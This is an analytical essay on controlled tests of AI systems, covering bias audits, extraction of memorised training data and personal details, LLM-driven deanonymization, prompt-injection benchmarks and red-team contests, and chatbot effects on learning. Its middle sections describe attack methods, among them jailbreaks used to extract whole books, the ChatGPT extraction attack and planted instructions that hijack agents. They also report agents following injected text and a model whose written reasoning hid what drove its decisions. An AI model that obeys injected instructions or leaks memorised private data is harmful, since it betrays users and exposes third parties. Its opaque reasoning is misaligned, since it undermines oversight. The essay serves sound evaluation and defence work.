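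To test for cultural bias, Yan Tao and colleagues in 2024 gave five of OpenAI's models questions from international surveys of values and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries. The models' answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's in most cases.

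Audits of political slant compare a model's replies to prompts from opposing sides of an argument. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and a matching request for a Republican one. Claude graded whether the two replies showed equal effort. Claude Opus 4.1 was rated even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than the company's earlier models on a test of about 500 prompts. Both companies chose the prompts and used their own models as judges.

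In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. More favourable results from other tests can also be correct, because a model may write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question. Readers also disagree about where the centre lies.

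### From an audit to harm in use

An and colleagues tried to estimate the real consequences of this bias. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass, and GPT-3.5's bias would raise White women's chances of passing by 1.4 percentage points and lower Black men's by the same amount. They calculated that, across the American labour force, this could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men.

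These totals assume that employers use such a model for entry-level jobs generally, with that cut-off and without a person changing the outcome. The cut-off matters because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average difference can move some applicants past one cut-off but have no effect at another. An audit doesn't record which model an employer uses, what instructions it receives or how often a recruiter overrules it. Finding out whether people follow biased advice requires experiments on people, and evidence of actual harm should be sought in lawsuits and company records.

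An audit that uses identical résumés can also underestimate harm, because it removes the differences in schooling and work history that exist between groups in real life. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that newer models were less biased on gender and race but still significantly biased on educational background. A model that overvalues famous universities could pass every test with swapped names and still put poorer applicants at a disadvantage.

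Most audits treat each decision as separate. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can develop new biases of their own as they make decisions and learn from the results. A hiring agent that remembers which recruits did well might come to prefer one group because of a few early successes, even if a test before deployment had found no difference between groups.

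Employers can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and a plausible reason for it. They would need to see the decision on an identical résumé under another name to know that the name had mattered.

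## Controlled tests of what models reveal from training data

Leaked training text is harder to test for than bias, which a researcher can audit by counting the answers to two versions of a prompt. The researcher must also be able to recognise training text, and most companies keep their data secret. Some researchers therefore study open models with public training data. Others compare a model's output with a huge collection of web pages that probably overlaps with the secret data, and count only matches too long to be a coincidence.

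### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples that showed statistical signs of memorisation. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI helped them check the samples against the training data. They found memorised text in 604 of the samples (33.5%). This figure does not measure how often GPT-2 copied text in general, because they had chosen the most suspicious samples.

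Much of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 non-news samples named individuals, and 32 samples contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The person had put these details online as the contact for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues still saw a privacy problem because a chatbot could produce them in an unrelated conversation. GPT-2 also combined details from different sources. One sample described a real murder but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

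GPT-2 reproduced some rare text, such as the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document. But a single document can repeat the same string many times. From a page full of Reddit links, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none under the same conditions.

Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. They compared its output with nine terabytes of web text, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. At first the model seemed safe because only 0.02% of its tokens were in such matches, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model without the chat training.

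The researchers then found an attack that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and raised its rate of copying training data about 150-fold. This showed that post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. When an output seemed to contain personal information, the information was real in 85.8% of cases.

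Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and gave it 90 days before they published. By early December, according to press reports, ChatGPT was cutting off the kind of request the attack relied on and warning that such requests might break the terms of use. This blocked one way to extract the text, but blocking requests does not change a model's weights. The attack had not worked on any other commercial model the researchers tried.

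### Whole books from commercial systems

Between August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial systems. They added a fourteenth, a novel published in July 2025, as a control, because none of the models could have seen it in training. They measured the share of a book that a system reproduced as m/|B|, where |B| is the book's length in words and m counts only matching words in near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

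| System | Share of the book | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. *Harry Potter* and *1984* are still in copyright in the United States. The researchers supplied no more than a sentence or two of each book, so the rest came from the model. They failed to extract the control novel, as expected, and also failed with *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012.

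The table does not rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one and mostly report the single run that extracted the most. They state that their results do not show that Claude memorises more than the others. A more intensive procedure extracted more text from GPT-4.1, so its 4% is a minimum. The books are not typical either, because the researchers mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised. Even so, most runs recovered 10% or less.

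The researchers informed the companies on 9 September 2025, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems 90 days later. All four models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how well their successors resist extraction. The experiment shows that safeguards in finished products had failed to stop models from reproducing long passages, although paying $120 for an imperfect copy makes no sense as a way to pirate a novel.

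### Why a matched control matters

Cooper and colleagues set out to show why a test for memorisation needs a comparison with unseen text. They re-examined a method that treats a quotation as memorised if a prompt shorter than the quotation can make the model produce it. The method succeeded with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It succeeded just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. The test therefore can't show that Llama memorised the Gretzky line, although the model may well have done so.

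The unseen passages serve as matched controls, of the same kind and length as the suspected training text. The researcher scores each passage by the probability that the model generates it, and for a suspected training passage s and N controls computes

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as s, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A researcher who accepts false alarms in 1% of cases can call the passage memorised, but one who accepts them in only 0.1% cannot.

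Longer passages made the Wikipedia test more sensitive and less prone to chance matches, which were a problem at ten tokens but hardly at 50. With exact probabilities and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the share of memorised passages above the baseline was 2.64% at 50 tokens and 1.06% at ten.

The critique weakens studies that counted short matches without a control or used prompts that contained part of the answer. Cooper and colleagues list several such studies from 2023 to 2026. The ChatGPT result is much stronger evidence. Nasr and colleagues had checked that, apart from quotations, news articles written after the datasets shared no run of more than 25 tokens with them. To be safe, they then required matches to be twice that long. The GPT-2 total of 604 is less certain because it includes lists of numbers and countries that a good model might produce without copying, but a model could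 not plausibly guess a stranger's fax number or a random 36-character identifier.

The book study used only one control novel, not a matched one for each title, so it doesn't meet the new standard. However, I doubt anyone would attribute 6,658 words of *Harry Potter* to chance.

 Cooper helped to lead both studies, so he is not a neutral judge of the earlier one, but anyone can apply the method.

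Other researchers had concluded that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text outside their training data. Cooper and colleagues think this conclusion is too strong, partly because the data may have contained near-copies of the supposedly unseen text.

Their tests also show that much memorised text is impractical to extract. Using a newer Dan Brown novel for comparison, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% word for word. They found effectively no memorisation of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

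### Private facts are not like famous books

Results for *Harry Potter* can't be applied to personal data, which needs its own tests. The novel is copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a private person's phone number may appear only once or twice.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with public training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in that data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

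Even these low figures overstate memorisation, because the prompt often contained most of the answer. If a page mentions Maria Lopez, "maria.lopez@gmail.com" is a fair guess. The researchers measured such hints by taking the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer and dividing its length by that of the answer. This ratio averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model got right and 0.50 for those it missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts with weak hints, successes fell to almost zero in every language.

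Given only a person's name or similar details, the same model produced the right email address in 0.06% of cases and almost never the right phone number. Most of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses that followed the usual pattern of first name and surname. With strong hints, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data, which a matched control would reveal.

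This does not show that training data is safe from disclosure. A model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed, and a test that uses only weak hints excludes such cases. The models tested were also small and had no chatbot training, and larger models tend to memorise more.

Fine-tuning on private documents is riskier. In a study of diffusion models, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model, which writes from left to right and had 1.1 billion parameters, on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Given the preceding text and 10,000 attempts, an attacker would have had at least an even chance of recovering 213 of 3,000 email addresses, but only 5 of 3,000 phone numbers. For a diffusion model of the same size, which fills in missing tokens over several rounds, the figures were 16 and 0. Enron addresses often consisted of a first name and a surname,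 so the ordinary model may have guessed some of the 213, and the phone numbers are a better guide to what it memorized. The result still matters for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence and then lets outsiders use it.

### Guessing traits and naming anonymous authors

A model can also disclose a fact that was never in its training data, by working it out from what someone has written. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. A complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, points to Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People had assigned the correct answers after reading the same profiles, so the score measures agreement with a careful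 human reader. The models were far faster and cheaper than the human readers.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether LLMs could identify people by name, rather than just infer their traits. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. They then gave summaries of the profiles to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

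The researchers also tested the agent on people whose names they did not know. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, 33 of whom had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33. The researchers had to check these by hand and judged nine to be right, though they can't be certain.

In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its proposed matches were right, the system correctly matched 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that relies on structured data such as lists of employers and cities. People who wrote more were easier to find. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film comments into two artificial accounts and tried to reunite them, the system at 90% precision correctly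 matched 3.1% of users with one film in common between the accounts and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

These tests flatter the attack in one respect, because every account had a match to find. If only a share π of accounts has one, precision becomes

πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

where T is the share of matchable accounts that the system identifies correctly, W the share of them that it matches to the wrong person, and F the share of unmatchable accounts for which it proposes anyone at all. With T at 45% and both W and F at 0.5%, precision is 99% if every account has a match, but only 47% if one in 100 does.

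Lermen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who acts only on the most confident matches could identify about 9% of matchable Reddit users at 90% precision, even if just one account in 10,000 had a match. This is their least secure result. It requires a false-match rate of about one in a million or less among unmatchable accounts, and they had only about 5,000 such accounts to measure it with. Even if none of the 5,000 were falsely matched, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

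Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link to their LinkedIn pages are less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous, so 67% is probably too high for a careful whistleblower. Some of the Hacker News posts may also have been in the models' training data, but longer reasoning improved the matching, which memorisation alone would not explain.

### How likely is a private person's data to surface?

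In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot is very unlikely to produce a particular private person's details from memory. The 0.02% that Nasr and colleagues measured before their attack amounts to roughly one copied 50-token passage in every 500 replies of 500 tokens each. Most copied passages contain nothing private. Of the 604 memorised samples from GPT-2, 16 contained a private individual's contact details. These are rough figures from old models and artificial prompts. The 2026 tests of personal data covered only small open models, so none of these studies gives a rate for the chatbots of late 2026.

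The risk is higher for people whose details appear in many places, such as a volunteer whose phone number is at the bottom of every page of a club's website, and for people named in documents a company has used to fine-tune a model. A chatbot with web access can also look up an address that is still online, even if the model hasn't memorised it.

People are rarely identified from their own writing by accident, since someone has to go looking. But for a person who has posted for years under a pseudonym, this is the more serious danger, because a search costs a few dollars and needs no leak. Deduplication and differential privacy do not protect against it, because the attacker supplies the posts in the prompt.

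## Controlled tests of resistance to prompt injection

Neither training nor filters can rule out prompt injection, so testers measure how often it still works. They give an agent a legitimate task, place hostile text in something it has to read, and record what it does.

### How the tests work

Suppose an agent's task is to book the cheapest hotel room for Friday on a simulated travel site. The testers have added a line to one guest review that tells AI assistants to book the most expensive suite. After the run, they check separately whether the agent booked the cheapest room and whether it booked the suite. An agent that gave up whenever a page looked suspicious would never book the suite, but it would also fail to book the room the user wanted. Careful testers therefore also run the task without the planted line, to see whether a defence has made the agent worse at ordinary work.

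The attack success rate depends on whether testers count successful attempts or tasks with at least one success. If they make ten attempts on each of 100 tasks and 20 attempts succeed, each on a different task, the rate is 2% per attempt and 20% per task. If all 20 successes fall on two tasks, the rate is 2% by either count. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report what they counted and how many attempts they made.

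Many tests use a fixed list of attacks. These tests are cheap to run and give every model the same attacks. But the attacks predate the newest defence, and developers can train a model on them or on similar ones. The model may then resist the known wordings and still follow a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on how the agent responded to the last. Published defences that did well against fixed attacks have often failed when testers adapted their attacks.

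### The public competition of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest, with the UK government's AI Security Institute as a sponsor and judge. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models, without knowing which model they faced. The 44 simulated scenarios included a medical assistant with access to other patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the institute could review appeals.

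That is about 3.4% of attempts. The organisers mostly used a different rate, the share of user sessions in which the attacker succeeded, which was 12.7%. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid the attack in outside data, compared with 5.7% when they typed it into the chat. For forbidden actions the gap was wider, at 36.8% and 4.2%. This isn't a clean comparison, because participants chose their own attacks and one of the four scenario categories has no figure for hidden attacks. Still, a gap this large fits the theory that models have trouble telling outside data apart from instructions.

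Every model in the contest broke every type of rule at least once. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, the models carried out 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models carried out nearly all of them. These percentages are high partly because every attack had already worked on at least one model. They measure how well proven attacks transfer to other models, not how often a new attacker would succeed.

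Attacks carried over especially well from resistant models to weaker ones, and between models from the same company. One attack, changed only slightly for each task, worked on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack on average, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant, and longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. Gray Swan sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it, but too many attacks succeeded for that interest to explain the result.

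### The rates that developers publish

Developers report safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In Anthropic's cards, the success rates of prompt injections vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through the screen, injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later card, gives a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same kind of task.

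The September card for Fable 5.1 contains both a fixed and an adaptive test. In the fixed test, Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its competitions and ran them in 37 scenarios that covered coding, other tools and screen control. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most others were between 24% and 53%.

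Anthropic published this comparison, so its fairness needs checking. Anthropic excluded models that people had attacked in the relevant competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make that model look worse. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special filters for injection, while the rivals may have had extra safeguards, which would favour the rivals. Other safety filters handed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no visible difference. One of 1,653 attacks succeeded against the older model and four of 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself.

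Attacks succeeded far more often in the adaptive test. Gray Swan trained attack software on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, the software succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. On coding tasks in the fixed test, 15 attempts had produced a success in only 0.3% of cases, which on its own would suggest that the model was almost immune. The two tests used different scenarios, so the software's training may not account for the whole gap.

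The models also rank differently in the two tests. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 in the fixed test but better in the adaptive one, where 2.68% of attacks on it succeeded with reasoning switched on. Only 0.3% succeeded against Sonnet 5, a less capable model than either. Perhaps the attack software, which was trained on older Claude models, works better against some of their successors than others.

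Anthropic also tested its models with "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The table shows how much the setting, the number of attempts and added safeguards matter:

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen control | One attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
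| Opus 4.6, browser | Share of successful attacks | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Share of successful attacks | 0.68% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | – |
| Fable 5.1, adaptive coding test | Each attempt | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5.1, adaptive coding test | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Small samples also make these rates uncertain. The 0.68% for Mythos Preview is one success in 148, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

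Readers also cannot treat figures from successive cards as a trend, because a rising attack success rate can mean that the testers have improved. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) cited a rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's card for Fable 5, in an adaptive coding test with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5 without probes and 2.42% with them. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the attacker, the scenarios or the safeguards.

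OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show the same pattern as the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, treats prompt injection separately from jailbreaks.

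Published rates go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after that model's card. The comparison with rival companies therefore predates both GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2. Rates from different companies are also hard to compare, even for models of the same date, if the attacker, task and safeguards all differ. In October, Salbego's *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (2026) proposed a method, based on a study of 14 models, that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time.

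### One attempt and a hundred

Repeated attempts add up for prompt injection just as they do for the extraction of memorised text. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore loses to a patient attacker more often than not.

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Suppose instead that 10% of attempts succeed on one task in ten, and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on only the vulnerable tasks, or about 10% of the total rather than 63%.

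The adaptive test of Fable 5.1 looks more like this second case. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of a particular scenario resisting all 200 attempts would be less than one in 200 million, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern on screen-control tasks. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost always include a success, but the measured rate was 78.6%. The formula comes closer in Gray Swan's fixed test, where Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.4% for one attempt predicts about 5.8% for 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 4.8%.

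Attempts may also be near-copies of one another rather than independent, in which case a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Outcomes are also linked if one email goes to 1,000 people whose assistants use the same model. The attack may fail on nearly all of them or work on a large share at once, and a reader can't tell from a 1% average which to expect.

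### More examples, weaker defence

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm conducted the study that Zorz reported in November 2026, in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. They used two automatic attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith's attacks succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer's succeeded in 33.39% and yielded 4,282.

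The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most successful attack worked against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other copy in 11. A gap of eight tasks is weak evidence by itself, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

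They attribute this at least partly to repetition. A tool that has found a trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks meant to enforce variety, but the checks compared wording, so trivial changes to the text could satisfy them. An agent trained on thousands of versions of a few attacks may learn to resist those few and little else. For the same reason, a company's statement that its agent has faced thousands of attacks is not very informative unless the company also states how many different kinds there were.

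The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The two rates come from different sets of tasks, so adaptation explains only part of the difference. When there was no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after the training, up from 61.86% before.

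### Progress since 2023, and real exposure

No one can reliably express the improvement since 2023 as a percentage, because the first demonstrations of indirect injection that year included no success rates and later tests have used different attacks and tasks. The best evidence of progress comes from comparing models on the same test. In screen-control tasks, the success rate of single attempts fell from 17.8% against Opus 4.6 to 0.43% against Mythos Preview. The best models now resist nearly all of Gray Swan's fixed attacks. In the spring 2025 competition, attackers got every model to perform every type of forbidden behaviour at least once.

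Resistance to known attacks has improved a great deal in some models, but in the September comparison attacks still succeeded against most of Anthropic's rivals in at least a quarter of cases within 15 attempts. Improvement against a trained attacker is much less certain, and greater capability does not seem to make a model more resistant. In the coding test, Fable 5.1 did barely better than Fable 5 and much worse than Sonnet 5.

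A laboratory rate also answers a narrower question than most users have. It is the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it. The expected number of successful attacks is

N × h × p

where N is the number of texts the agents read, h the share that contain an attack, and p the success rate. Suppose a company's agents read a million emails a month and one in 10,000 contains an attack, which makes 100 attacks. At Fable 5.1's 0.1% on fixed attacks, the company should expect one success in about ten months. At the 2.05% of the adaptive test with probes, it should expect two a month, and at Opus 4.6's 17.8%, about 18.

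The tests measure only p, and usually under conditions more favourable than real attackers have. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know how a company has set up its agent, and they risk discovery with every attempt. But they can spend longer than a test lasts and can choose the least protected product. h has to be estimated from records of systems in use, and it may well rise as agents gain access to more that is worth stealing.

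## Experiments on learning, skill and reasoning

Tests of bias, memorisation and prompt injection measure what a model does, but studying whether chatbots weaken human thinking requires experiments on people. Researchers usually randomly assign some participants to work with a chatbot, then compare them with the other participants when both groups work without help.

### Offloading and effortful practice

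In 2016 the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed research on cognitive offloading, which they defined broadly enough to include tilting one's head to read a crooked sign. They argued that people decide whether to offload partly by judging how well they would do unaided, and that these judgements are often wrong.

Offloading usually improves performance on the task at hand, but it can have drawbacks later. People tend to remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, which psychologists call the Google effect. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) describes early research that extends this finding from search engines to chatbots.

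The worry that chatbots weaken skills comes from research on "desirable difficulties", which are obstacles that make practice harder but learning more durable. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short text and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the text recalled 81% of it, compared with 75% for the other group. After a week, the rereading group recalled 42% and the other group 56%. The theory predicts that if a chatbot removes the hard part of practice, people will produce good work at the time but have weaker skills later.

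Others think that offloading frees the mind for harder work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that if ChatGPT makes an undemanding essay easier to write, the brain "can work on other things". Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, similarly considered whether a chatbot could find and explain information, leaving people more capacity to weigh it. The two theories are compatible, and which one applies depends on which part of a task produces the learning and what people do with the effort they save.

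### What the experiments measure

Most experiments measure how people perform with a chatbot and shortly after it is removed, and very few test for a lasting change in ability. For example, a pupil might get full marks on her algebra homework with a chatbot, then fail a test on the same topic without it that afternoon. By the summer she may have caught up through revision, or she may still be behind, so only a test in the summer can show a lasting change in her ability.

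Nearly all of these experiments also teach people something new, so they can show that people learned less with a chatbot but not that anyone lost an existing skill.

To compare experiments that use different tests, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread:

d = (mean with AI − mean without AI) / standard deviation

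If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. An experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, or 400 for an effect of 0.2 and 25 for an effect of 0.8. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects, and their estimates of the effects they do detect tend to be too large.

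### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the autumn 2023 Turkish school trial that the United Nations panel cited. The researchers divided about 50 high-school classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, into three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised on their own and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems.

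During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window connected to GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which also used GPT-4 but had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, along with an instruction to give hints and not answers. These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences between the pupils:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
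|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, but GPT Base lowered exam scores by 17%. The often-quoted 17% is relative to a low average, and the absolute drop was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils mainly used GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly, so it might also have harmed learning by teaching pupils wrong methods. However, pupils did much worse on practice problems where it tended to make logical errors, its most common kind, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove one source of harm but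 might tempt pupils to rely on them more.

Pupils who used GPT Tutor avoided the loss but made no gain in the exams, even though the tool more than doubled their practice scores. High marks on assisted work are therefore poor evidence of learning. The hints alone may not have prevented the loss, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. Each exam came directly after the practice, so the trial doesn't show whether pupils who used GPT Base were still behind a month later.

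The pupils misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they had not.

### Programmers and fractions

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning on the job. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the complete code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the 17% relative drop in Turkey.

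The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. In an earlier pilot with only 20 people, the effect was 1.7. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, perhaps because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

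Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic programme, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

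| How they used the assistant | People | Average time, in minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
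| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so the table is not a reliable guide to how to use a chatbot. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of everyone who worked without AI. Those 12 may have been the more curious half of their group, and the more curious half of the group without AI might have scored well above 67%.

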